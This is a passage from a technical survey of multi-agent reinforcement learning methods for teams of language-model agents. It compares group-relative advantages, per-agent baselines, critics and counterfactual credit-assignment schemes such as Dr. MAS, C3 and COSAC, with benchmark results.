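Every agent uses this advantage to update its own weights. Unlike GRPO, the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, clip the updates or penalise drift from a reference model. If four pairs of summaries score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. Both summaries in the best pair become more likely, even if only one of them was good.

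Liu, Liang and colleagues tested MAGRPO with two Qwen3 models of 1.7 billion parameters each. In one task, the first agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the second writes a detailed one. In the other task, the agents expand the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction. One agent covers the background, and the other covers the methods and experiments. The agents work at the same time and don't see each other's text. The table gives scores as percentages of the reward scale. The other methods involved no training.

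| Method | Summaries | Introductions | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 36.7 | 44.9 | 6.5 |
| Two agents in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 2.1 |
| Two agents in sequence | 21.7 | 87.7 | 4.3 |
| One round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 |
| MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 | 2.1 |

The agents learned to coordinate without communicating, since the reward depends on how the two texts fit together. But the reward measures only the texts' lengths, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words. A summary could misrepresent the post and still earn the maximum reward, so high scores aren't evidence that the writing was better.

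A later study, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that much of the gain comes from training on this particular reward. A single 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with ordinary GRPO scored 91.7 and 91.0, close to the 93.5 and 93.1 measured for MAGRPO in the same study. The two-agent team took less than half as long to respond because its agents worked in parallel.

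*DecArena* (2026), a study of large decentralised teams, still uses a simple team advantage, normalising rewards across eight complete team runs per task. It starts training from a supervised model and penalises drift from that model.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

In the writing tasks, each agent always responds to a fixed prompt, so comparing its responses within a group is fair. Once agents read one another's outputs, the comparison is no longer fair, because an agent's prompt can vary within the group. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that plain GRPO still compares the responses.

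Zhao and colleagues propose AT-GRPO, for agent- and turn-wise GRPO, which samples several outputs at each step instead of several complete runs:

1. The agent reads its current prompt and writes $K$ alternative outputs. The experiments use $K=4$.
2. The environment scores each alternative immediately.
3. GRPO's formula turns the $K$ scores into advantages, which the method stores as training data for that agent.
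4. The team continues from the alternative with the highest score, and the next agent does the same.

In the running example, the solver might read one plan and answer 33, 66, 16 and 66. The two correct answers, both 66, each get an advantage of +1, and the other two each get −1. The checker then receives one of the correct answers. Each comparison is limited to one task, one agent and one turn, so all the answers being compared respond to the same text.

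Following only the best alternative keeps the cost down. With two agents, four turns and four alternatives, AT-GRPO generates 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 outputs. Exploring every branch would also ensure fair comparisons, but according to Liu, Chen and colleagues this takes

$$N_{\text{calls}}=\frac{nK(K^H-1)}{K-1}$$

calls for $n$ agents and $H$ turns, or 680 in this case.

The method that uses less compute has two drawbacks. It works only if an output's immediate score predicts whether the team will eventually succeed, an assumption Zhao and colleagues state. A solver's answer can meet this condition, but a plan may be hard to score until another agent has tried to follow it. Continuing from the best output also changes what later agents see. If a solver is right half the time, the best of four independent answers is right about 94% of the time. A checker would then see wrong answers in only about 6%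 of its prompts during training, but in half of them after training.

The score itself combines two rewards:

$$r_{t,i}=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{team}}+r_{t,i}^{\text{local}},$$

with $\alpha=1$ throughout. In programming, a coder writes a solution and a tester writes test cases. The team reward is the share of hidden tests that the solution passes. The coder's local reward gives a weight of 0.1 to code that compiles, 0.1 to code that runs and 0.8 to the share of hidden tests passed. The tester's depends mainly on whether a known correct solution passes its tests. Suppose the code runs but passes only 6 of 10 hidden tests. The team reward is 0.6 and the coder's local reward is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.68, for a total of 1.28. A tester with a full local reward of 1 gets 1.6, so it isn't penalised as heavily for the coder's mistakes.

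Zhao and colleagues trained teams of two on puzzles, programming and maths. The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Plan-Path requires finding a route across a grid.

| Training of the team | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
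| Plain GRPO | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 53.2 |
| AT-GRPO, shared policy | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 56.8 |
| AT-GRPO, isolated policies | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 40.0 | 56.6 |

With the larger model, plain GRPO left the team worse than no training on all six programming and maths benchmarks, including two that the table leaves out. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons. But with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO equalled or beat the untrained team on five of the six, and the larger model's drop on AIME 2025 was only one problem out of 30. AT-GRPO avoided these losses, though its gains on CodeContests and OlympiadBench were half a point or less. Its most striking success was on Sokoban, but only with the larger model; the smaller one reached at most 11.5%.

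The puzzle rewards contained a lot of guidance. In Plan-Path, for instance, the planner earned credit for moves on a shortest path. To test how much this guidance helped, Zhao and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter team with only a reward for solving the puzzle and an output-format check. Accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path, so the guidance helped only slightly.

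They also compared AT-GRPO with MAPoRL on GSM8K, using Phi-3-mini, and AT-GRPO scored 88.7% to MAPoRL's 81.0%. But one of AT-GRPO's agents could run Python code, and its team scored 84.4% even before training, so the difference in workflow was enough to put it ahead.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of agents. A team of seven, with several solvers and a judge, scored 47.7% on the 2024 AIME after AT-GRPO and 34.1% after plain GRPO. The two-agent teams in the main experiment scored higher, with 50.0% for a shared policy and 57.0% for separate ones.

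### Shared or isolated policies

In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiments, isolated policies did better on programming, by 3.1 points on LiveCodeBench, 1.0 on APPS and 3.0 on CodeContests. The two programming agents do quite different jobs, since one writes code and the other writes tests. On OlympiadBench, a maths benchmark, the shared policy scored 39.6% and the isolated policies 35.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two maths agents have more in common, because the one that writes programs also has to reason about the problem.

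This explanation fits the larger model less well. With Qwen3-8B, isolated policies scored 7.0 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 4.8 higher on the 2025 AIME, and the two designs were almost equal on OlympiadBench. A larger model might benefit less from the other role's data, but two sizes of one model family aren't enough to establish a rule. Isolated policies also have twice as many trained weights.

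### The Plan-Path test

Zhao and colleagues tested joint training more directly on Plan-Path with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A tool agent writes a program that prints a list of moves. A planning agent reads the program and its output, then gives the final list. The table shows the results of this test alongside the main experiment's scores for untrained agents and plain GRPO.

| Training | Accuracy |
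|---|---|
| Untrained single agent | 5% |
| Untrained team | 10% |
| Each agent trained alone, then combined | 16% |
| Team trained together with plain GRPO | 82% |
| Team trained together with AT-GRPO | 96% |
| The same team with the two policies swapped | 6% |

Separate training improved the agents, which scored 11.0% and 14.5% when tested alone, but combining them barely helped. Training them as a team added another 80 percentage points. Plain GRPO accounts for 66 of these, so most of the gain on this task comes from training the agents together, not from AT-GRPO's fairer comparisons. According to Zhao and colleagues, the tool agent learned to write standard search algorithms, while the planning agent learned to check the results and correct the moves.

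The agents trained separately never saw the kind of prompt a teammate would give them. They might have done much better if each had trained inside the team while the other stayed frozen. The comparison therefore shows the value of practising with a teammate, but doesn't show that both agents have to learn at the same time.

The swap test runs the planner's weights with the tool agent's instructions, and the tool agent's weights with the planner's instructions. The drop to 6% shows that the two sets of weights had specialised in different jobs. It doesn't show whether each agent had adapted to its own partner, because a policy trained only to check moves might be bad at writing programs with any partner. Pairing a tool agent from one training run with a planner from another would test that.

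### A baseline for each agent

AT-GRPO deals with differences between prompts. Another problem is that some agents act more often than others, or only in certain runs. Feng and colleagues show that an agent's rewards can then have a very different average and spread from the team's.

Let the team's rewards have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and let the rewards attached to agent $k$'s outputs have mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$. Plain GRPO gives each of these outputs the advantage $A=(R-m)/s$. To find its average square, split the numerator into two parts:

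$$R-m=(R-m_k)+(m_k-m).$$

The first part averages zero over agent $k$'s outputs, so the cross term disappears when both sides are squared and averaged. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_k[A^2]=\frac{s_k^2+(m_k-m)^2}{s^2}.$$

Across all the rollouts in a group, the average squared advantage is always 1. For one agent it can be much larger. Suppose one rollout in ten succeeds, so that $m=0.1$ and $s=0.3$. The checker acts once in the successful rollout and once in one of the failures, so $m_k=0.5$ and $s_k=0.5$. Its average squared advantage is

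$$\frac{0.25+0.16}{0.09}\approx4.6.$$

The checker's two outputs get advantages of +3 and about −0.33, so its average squared advantage is about 4.6. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's gradient grows in proportion to the agent's average squared advantage, apart from a correction for any correlation between rewards and gradients, which they found to be small. The checker's gradients would therefore typically be about 2.1 times as large as with an average squared advantage of 1.

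The difference between the two means mostly adds noise, which can be large when there are only a few samples. Adding the same constant to all of an agent's advantages doesn't change its average gradient, because raising the probability of one output has to lower that of others. The mismatch in standard deviations gives some agents larger steps than others.

The remedy in Dr. MAS is to use each agent's own statistics:

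$$A_k=\frac{R-m_k}{s_k}.$$

The average square is now 1 for every agent, and the checker's outputs get +1 and −1. If an agent acts several times in a rollout, its reward counts once for each output. The method gives the same advantages as plain GRPO when every agent acts once in every rollout, and differs only when agents act a varying number of times. One limitation is that an agent with a single output in the whole group gets an advantage of zero, because its average reward is just the reward for that output.

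Feng and colleagues tested this on a maths team with a solver and a verifier, and on a search team with three agents. In the search team, a verifier calls either a search agent for more evidence or an answer agent for the final response. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each question.

| Team and model | Shared, plain GRPO | Shared, Dr. MAS | Isolated, plain GRPO | Isolated, Dr. MAS |
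|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS did better in all eight comparisons, usually by one to five points. The margin was larger for the 7-billion-parameter search team with isolated policies. Under plain GRPO, this team learned to stop calling the search agent, and its score fell to 28.0. Feng and colleagues attribute this to oversized gradients. They report an average relative improvement of 15.2% for search, but without this case it would be about 5%. The main benefit of Dr. MAS may be that it prevents occasional training failures.

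Feng and colleagues tested each half of the correction on the same case. Using only the agent's own mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, and using only its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9. Different step sizes seem to have done more harm than different averages. They also measured gradients in the smaller search team, where plain GRPO produced repeated spikes, the largest in the search agent, while Dr. MAS kept all three agents' gradients much smoother.

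Stable training also made it practical to combine models of different sizes. When Feng and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter verifier but used 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering, the team performed almost as well as one of only larger models and cost 41.8% less to run.

Dr. MAS still compares responses to different prompts, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that assigning credit between agents and turns still causes instability. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the robustness of GRPO in teams as largely neglected, and adds robust RL techniques to stabilise training.

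### Replacing groups with critics

A critic predicts the expected reward directly, so there is no need to compare several outputs for the same prompt. Liu, Liang and colleagues avoided critics in MAGRPO, arguing that the usual central critics scale poorly to the enormous number of texts a language model can read and write. Liu, Chen and colleagues, a group with two of the same researchers, later tested two versions of a critic.

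CoLLM-CC has one central critic, which reads the histories of all the agents, $\mathbf h_t$. After each turn it produces the signal

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(\mathbf h_{t+1})-V(\mathbf h_t).$$

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 before a turn and 0.8 after it. With no immediate reward and $\gamma=1$, the signal is +0.3, so training makes both agents' outputs in that turn more likely. Judging the turn this way doesn't require finishing the task several times. Training also adjusts the critic to make $\delta_t^2$ smaller, so its predictions should improve. After training, developers can discard the critic, and the agents work independently.

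CoLLM-DC uses decentralised critics, one for each agent, and each critic receives only its own agent's history. The formula is the same, with $h_{i,t}$ in place of $\mathbf h_t$. This makes the team's reward harder to predict. Suppose one agent writes a helper function and another writes the main program. Early in training, the main program ignores the helper and the team's average reward is 0.4. Later it uses the helper and the average rises to 0.8. The first agent's history may look the same in both cases, so its critic can't detect the change from that history. Until it has learned from enough new runs, it will keep predicting 0.4 and reward the agent for almost anything it writes. A central critic also receives the partner's history, so it can detect that the partner's behaviour has changed.

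Liu, Chen and colleagues compared both versions with a form of MAGRPO that explores every branch. They used four samples per history for writing and programming. Four samples would have required 680 calls per episode on the four-turn Minecraft tasks, so they used two there, which required 60. Following a single path with a critic requires eight calls.

All the teams had two agents. The first two rows of the table are percentages of the reward scale, and the third is the average pass rate on programming problems. The last two rows measure how closely a building in Minecraft matched its specification.

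| Task | Turns | MAGRPO | Decentralised critics | Central critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Programming | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Minecraft lettering | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Minecraft house | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

Both kinds of critic slightly beat sampled returns on the writing tasks, where the reward arrives after one turn and gives partial credit. The differences are so small that the simplest method is a reasonable choice there. In programming, where one wrong token can make the whole program fail, the decentralised critics became unstable late in training and ended 15 points below MAGRPO. The central critic finished about one point above MAGRPO, but its training settled after about 2,000 steps instead of 5,000.

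The central critic's advantage should be greatest in long tasks, where exploring every branch takes so much computation. The Minecraft results are consistent with this, but the size of the lead varied. The central critic beat MAGRPO by 18 points in the lettering task, where the agents build a word from blocks. In the house task, where the agents also have to fight off spiders, it led by less than two points, although its agents kept slightly more of their health. MAGRPO also scored lower partly because of the reduction to two samples. Decentralised critics did worst on both tasks, even though Liu, Chen and colleagues gave them information about the team's overall progress that such critics normally lack.

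*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* describes central critics as computationally demanding and unstable for language models. The Minecraft and programming experiments show that central critics can be stable with two agents of 3 to 4 billion parameters and up to four turns. Larger teams would be a harder test because the critic has to read every agent's history. MAPoRL has a similar difficulty, since each debater and its critic read all the earlier answers.

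Even a reliable central critic leaves the credit problem unsolved, since every agent still gets the same signal for a given turn.

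## Dividing a team reward among the agents

Over enough runs, such mistakes cancel out, and a plan that raises the success rate gets a positive advantage on average. But larger teams need more runs. Suppose the reward is a sum of independent, equally variable contributions from the agents. One agent then accounts for half the variance in a team of two and a sixteenth in a team of sixteen, so measuring its effect equally well takes about eight times as many runs in the larger team. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also find in *COSAC* that the noise in MAGRPO's shared signal grows in proportion to the number of agents.

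The scores alone are not enough to determine how much each agent contributed to them. Suppose two agents each answer a question and each is right half the time. One system always submits the first agent's answer, and another always submits the second's. Both systems succeed half the time, but the first agent affects the result only in the first system. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that such pairs of systems exist. A training method must therefore also relate the scores to particular outputs or estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

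### What an agent adds to the team

A *difference reward* is the team's reward minus the reward it would have received without one agent:

$$D_i=R(\tau)-R(\tau_{-i}).$$

Here $\tau_{-i}$ is the run with agent $i$ removed or its output replaced by a fixed default. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Wolpert and Tumer (2001).

The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of cooperative games. It also measures what an agent adds, but averages this over every possible set of teammates:

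$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, and $v(S)$ is the expected reward when only the agents in $S$ take part. If the agents join one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ join before agent $i$.

Suppose a solver always runs, and a planner and a checker are optional. With invented numbers, the success rates are:

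| Optional agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Planner only | 0.6 |
| Checker only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The planner adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The checker adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.6, the total gain over the solver alone. The difference rewards are 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the planner and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the checker. These add up to 0.7 because 0.1 of the gain requires both agents, and both difference rewards include it.

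Credits that add up are useful for dividing a payment, but training doesn't need them to. It needs credit that favours the outputs that help the actual team, and here the Shapley value can do worse. Suppose the planner can write either of two plans:

| Plan | Success without checker | Success with checker | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

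If the checker will always be present, plan 2 is better. The difference reward is higher for plan 2, but the Shapley value is higher for plan 1 because half of the Shapley value depends on how well the plan works without a checker.

Difference rewards have a weakness when agents duplicate each other's work. If two search agents find the same essential fact, removing either one leaves the team reward unchanged, so both get zero credit. If both then learn to stop searching, the team loses the fact. The Shapley value would divide the credit equally between the two agents.

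### Comparing an output with its alternatives

A learning agent also needs to know which of its outputs were better than others. COMA, or counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, compares an agent's action with the other actions it could have taken. Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for agents with short lists of possible actions. A central critic estimates the value $Q$ of each action while holding the other agents' actions fixed, and the advantage is

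$$A_i=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'\mid o_i)\,Q\big(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},a')\big).$$

The *counterfactual baseline* is the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. Suppose the solver has written 33, which is wrong, and the checker accepts with probability 0.7. If accepting is worth 0 and rejecting is worth 0.8, the baseline is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. An action's advantage is its value minus the baseline, so rejecting gets +0.56 and accepting gets −0.24. The solver's mistake doesn't count against the checker, because the solver's answer is the same whether the checker accepts or rejects it.

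A language model has too many possible outputs to compute this sum exactly. Newer methods instead remove an agent's message, sample a few alternatives, or group outputs into a few types.

### Rerunning a team without one agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train a "thinker", which writes some reasoning, and a solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the solver answer alone. The thinker's credit in run $j$ is a difference reward:

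$$\Delta_j=R_{\text{joint}}^{(j)}-R_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}.$$

The solver can't get credit this way, since a team without a solver gives no answer. Its reward mixes the joint and solo scores, with more weight on the joint score if the thinker has helped in the past. Four team runs take eight model calls, and CCPO adds four solver calls.

Subtracting the solo score doesn't change the thinker's average gradient, provided that the solo run doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. Li and colleagues also give a condition under which it reduces noise, but they compare it with a reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. All runs in a group answer the same question, so the solver's chance of succeeding alone is the same in each. Subtracting the mean removes that shared chance and leaves only the luck of the individual solo attempts. The following group shows the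 problem:

| Run | Joint score | Solo score | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Runs 3 and 4 get equal credit, although the thinker's text led to a wrong answer in one and a right answer in the other. CCPO rescales the credits before it compares them, but equal credits stay equal. Using the average of the four solo scores would remove this noise, but it would also make the thinker's advantages the same as under plain GRPO.

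The results are mixed. The table compares CCPO with a shared reward on two sets of maths problems, with GRPO as the optimiser in both cases.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

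The MATH500 gains are one to two points and come from single training runs. With a different optimiser and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, CCPO scored 84.4 on MATH500, lower than the 87.0 scored with the shared reward. Li and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

They also tested a version without reruns, in which the thinker and solver rate themselves and each other. Each agent receives a score of +1 or −1 for the final answer, and the ratings shift this reward by less than 0.2. This version did about as well as CCPO overall. The LEAD-RL method bases credit on a judge's scores.

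*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) extends the removal of agents to a planner with several workers that search the web or run code. The planner and workers share the weights of one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The paper's method, SHARP, also computes a difference reward, although its name refers to Shapley values. It masks one worker's contribution, keeps the rest of the run, and checks whether the final answer is still correct. For the optional planner and checker above, removing one agent at a time would give credits of 0.5 and 0.2, which differ from their Shapley values.

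Agent $m$'s reward combines three parts:

$$\bar R_m=0.9\,R+0.9\,C_m+0.1\,T_m.$$

$R$ is 1 if the team's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $C_m$ is the agent's individual credit, and $T_m$ measures whether its tool calls were valid. Ignoring the tool term, a worker whose finding turns a wrong answer into a right one gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Another worker that adds nothing to the same run gets 0.9, and a worker that turns a right answer into a wrong one gets −0.9. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative values counted as zero, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. SHARP then normalises each agent's rewards separately, much as Dr. MAS does.

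SHARP averaged 32.6% on four benchmarks of research and multi-step questions, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, which gives the planner and workers the same reward, and 27.9% for a single agent trained with GRPO. On MuSiQue, which supplied the training questions, SHARP scored 50.8% and MATPO 47.0%, a gap of seven or eight questions out of 200. Giving individual credit only to the planner raised the score to 47.6%, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.0%. The reruns nearly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

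The credit assigned to each agent can't be more accurate than the team score it is based on. One of SHARP's test questions asks which party the governor of Virginia belonged to in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team answered accordingly. When the worker was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". *Who Deserves the Reward?* lists the worker as harmful, so the benchmark evidently accepts the planner's answer.

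Masking also puts the other agents in an unusual position. In another example from the same paper, the planner noticed that a tool's response was missing and answered from memory. Chen and colleagues point out that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, which is the same for every message it might have written. They compared real and empty messages from the first agent in a three-agent team. On 52 questions where the choice of message seemed to matter, a real message raised the score by only 0.02 on average, but it typically raised or lowered the score on a single question by about 0.20, though some of that variation is chance. These effects on single questions don't change the ranking of messages written at the same point, but they can distort comparisons between agents.

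### Replaying the team from a fixed point

C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State*, replaces a message with other messages the same agent could have written. The name stands for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, lists it as Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment and describes a language model that estimates how an altered run would have ended. In fact, C3 runs the rest of the team:

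1. The team completes a task, and the system records everything each agent reads and writes.
2. The system returns to the point where one agent was about to write. It keeps everything before that point and samples $n$ alternative messages.
3. The later agents finish the task $c$ times for each alternative.
4. Each alternative's advantage is its average score minus the average score of the others.

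With $\hat Q_j$ for the average score of alternative $j$,

$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\hat Q_k.$$

Chen and colleagues train a team of two with two alternative plans and four answers to each. If three of the four answers to a sound plan are correct and none of the answers to a bad plan are, the sound plan gets +0.75 and the bad one −0.75. After the sound plan, each correct answer gets 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33, and the wrong one gets −1. After the bad plan, all four answers get 0 because none did better or worse than the others. If the same results came from eight separate runs compared with one another, every failed run would get −0.375, including the one with the sound plan.

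Reusing the plans also means the agents write 2 + 8 = 10 messages instead of 16. C3 continues from every alternative, while AT-GRPO continues only from the one with the best immediate score, so C3 can evaluate a plan that can't be scored until the answer is seen.

The method has no trained critic, but its estimates contain sampling noise. If scores after a given message have variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in an advantage has variance

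$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)}.$$

With four alternatives, four continuations of each and a success rate of one half, this is about 0.083, or a standard deviation of 0.29. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. However, early messages in a long chain may make so little difference that this noise hides it. Chen and colleagues divided the continuations in half and measured how well the two halves agreed on the ranking of the first agent's messages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

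| Workflow | Messages per run | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.64 |
| Three agents | 3 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 |
| Five agents | 5 | 0.15 |
| Ten agents | 10 | 0.01 |

The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so a low value there is unsurprising. Other agents in a long chain may be easier to assess.

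C3 did much better than a critic at ranking messages in the two-agent team. Its rankings, based on four continuations per message, had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 new continuations. The critic, a small text encoder trained on the same kind of data, reached 0.29. A larger critic might do better, but training this one on two or four times as much data did not close the gap.

The main training comparison used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and limited each message to 512 tokens. On MATH500, C3 averaged 82.8% over five training runs, against 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, a form of PPO with a central critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this to only 89.5%. Much of the large gain in the first test may therefore have come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. MAGRPO reached 89.0% in the longer test but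 later collapsed to 1.9%. C3 used 120 million training tokens and MAPPO 192 million, but this test had only one training run per method.

Replaying is exact only if the system can restore everything that affects the rest of the run. This is easy when agents read only recorded text, but much harder when they edit a database or use a website that changes. Zhang shows that without such restoration, even the sign of an action's credit may be impossible to determine. Suppose an agent can use either of two search engines, and unrecorded signals always lead it to one that is working, so every run succeeds. The records would look the same whether the first engine always works and the second fails half the time, or the reverse.

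### Estimating credit without more scores

COSAC, the method from Deshmukh and colleagues, uses the scores of the original runs only. It sorts each agent's outputs into types, such as the choice of answer A, B, C or D, and fits a regression that predicts the team reward by adding a number for each agent's type:

$$\hat R(\mathbf a)=\sum_k\hat\varphi_k(a_k).$$

The agents act in a fixed order. COSAC samples what the later agents would write and uses the regression to predict the reward. Agent $k$'s credit is

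$$\hat A_k=\mathbb E[\hat R\mid a_1,\dots,a_k]-\mathbb E[\hat R\mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}],$$

the change in the predicted reward once agent $k$'s output is known. The credits of all the agents add up to the run's predicted reward minus its average.

For example, suppose the regression assigns 0.1 to a plan with the right method, 0.8 to the answer 66, and 0 to everything else. The planner finds the right method half the time. The solver answers 66 75% of the time after a right plan and 25% of the time after a wrong one. A right plan itself contributes 0.1, which is 0.05 above the average plan. It also raises the solver's expected contribution to 0.6, which is 0.2 above the average of 0.4. The planner's credit for a right plan is therefore +0.25, of which 0.2 comes from the plan's effect on the solver.

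These extra continuations need no scoring, which saves a lot when scoring involves slow tests or a compute-heavy judge. It saves little in maths, where comparing an answer with the stored one is almost instant and generating the text takes most of the time.

The additive formula is the main assumption. It can't represent a team that succeeds only when the planner and solver use the same format, because neither format is better on its own. Deshmukh and colleagues tested such a game, where two agents get +1 if both choose odd numbers or both choose even numbers, and −1 otherwise. They measured how far each method fell short during training, so lower is better. COSAC scored 0.144, worse than the shared reward at 0.104. Adding a term for each pair of choices improved COSAC to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly with larger groups of agents.

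In artificial decision problems with up to ten agents, where lower numbers are better, the shared reward did slightly better than COSAC for teams of two (0.116 against 0.125). The two methods were almost equal for teams of four, and COSAC did better for teams of ten (0.102 against 0.125). C3 did worse than both with ten agents (0.273) because its replays used up scores that the other methods used for more updates.

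The test with language models was very small. Four Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion parameters answered ten science questions, chosen because the agents disagreed at first and had room to improve. Each agent saw the earlier agents' reasoning and answers. The table shows the average reward at the end of training, with standard errors:

| What the team reward measured | Shared reward (MAGRPO) | C3 | COSAC |
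|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the correct answer | 0.838 ± 0.043 | 0.650 ± 0.112 | 0.910 ± 0.039 |
| An equal mix of the two | 0.897 ± 0.047 | 0.806 ± 0.072 | 0.925 ± 0.028 |
| Individual correctness | 0.922 ± 0.027 | 0.625 ± 0.081 | 0.903 ± 0.038 |

The plain team reward had a higher mean final score than COSAC when the reward measured individual correctness, but none of the differences in final score is large compared with the errors. COSAC learned faster in all three settings, with average rewards over training of 0.721, 0.747 and 0.757, compared with 0.663, 0.689 and 0.738 for the plain team reward. The scores come from the training questions, so they don't show whether the teams could answer new ones.

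A second test used ten programming tasks and four agents of 1.7 billion parameters each. COSAC averaged 0.948 over training, compared with 0.867 for the shared reward, but one task accounted for 81% of the difference. In 22 of 30 pairs of training runs, both methods reached the same final score.

### Larger teams and changing membership

The next table shows how the extra work grows if each agent acts once. The C3 row is for four alternatives at every step with four continuations each, and the COSAC row is for four continuations per agent, as in the programming test.

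| Method | What it needs | 4 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | scored runs with every smaller team | 15 | 1,023 | about 10³⁰ |
| Removing one agent at a time | scored reruns | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| C3 | scored continuations | 64 | 160 | 1,600 |
| COSAC | unscored continuations | 16 | 40 | 400 |

The amounts of compute the four methods use aren't directly comparable. C3's continuations also serve as training data, and those for later agents are short. But C3 can't simply spread a few alternative messages over a large team. With eight in total and five or more decision points, some points have only one message, with nothing to compare it to. SHARP can save time by computing credit for only some of the workers, but it then gives the others zero credit, as if they had made no difference.

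Dividing the reward is also harder when a team creates agents as it runs. An orchestrator might create a third worker to look up prices in one run and to test code in another. Comparing the rewards of "worker 3" across these runs would mix unrelated jobs. COSAC relies on a fixed sequence of agents, and its regression has no fitted values for a new agent. C3 is better suited to changing teams because all its alternatives start from the same recorded point, whatever happened in other runs. Chen and colleagues include changing teams in their theory but tested only fixed workflows.

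The effect of removing a worker is also ambiguous when an orchestrator could replace it. If the rest of the run stays fixed, as in SHARP, the comparison measures how much the team used that worker's output. If the orchestrator can respond, it may create another worker to do the same job, and the removed worker then gets almost no credit. Keeping the run fixed is more useful for training the worker, and letting the orchestrator respond is more useful for deciding whether to create it.

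### Credit for not calling an agent

Sometimes the best decision is to leave an agent out. Suppose a planner succeeds on 70% of tasks when it answers directly and 60% when it calls a worker whose reports tend to make its answers worse. A plain team reward favours answering directly on average, as long as the planner tries both options.

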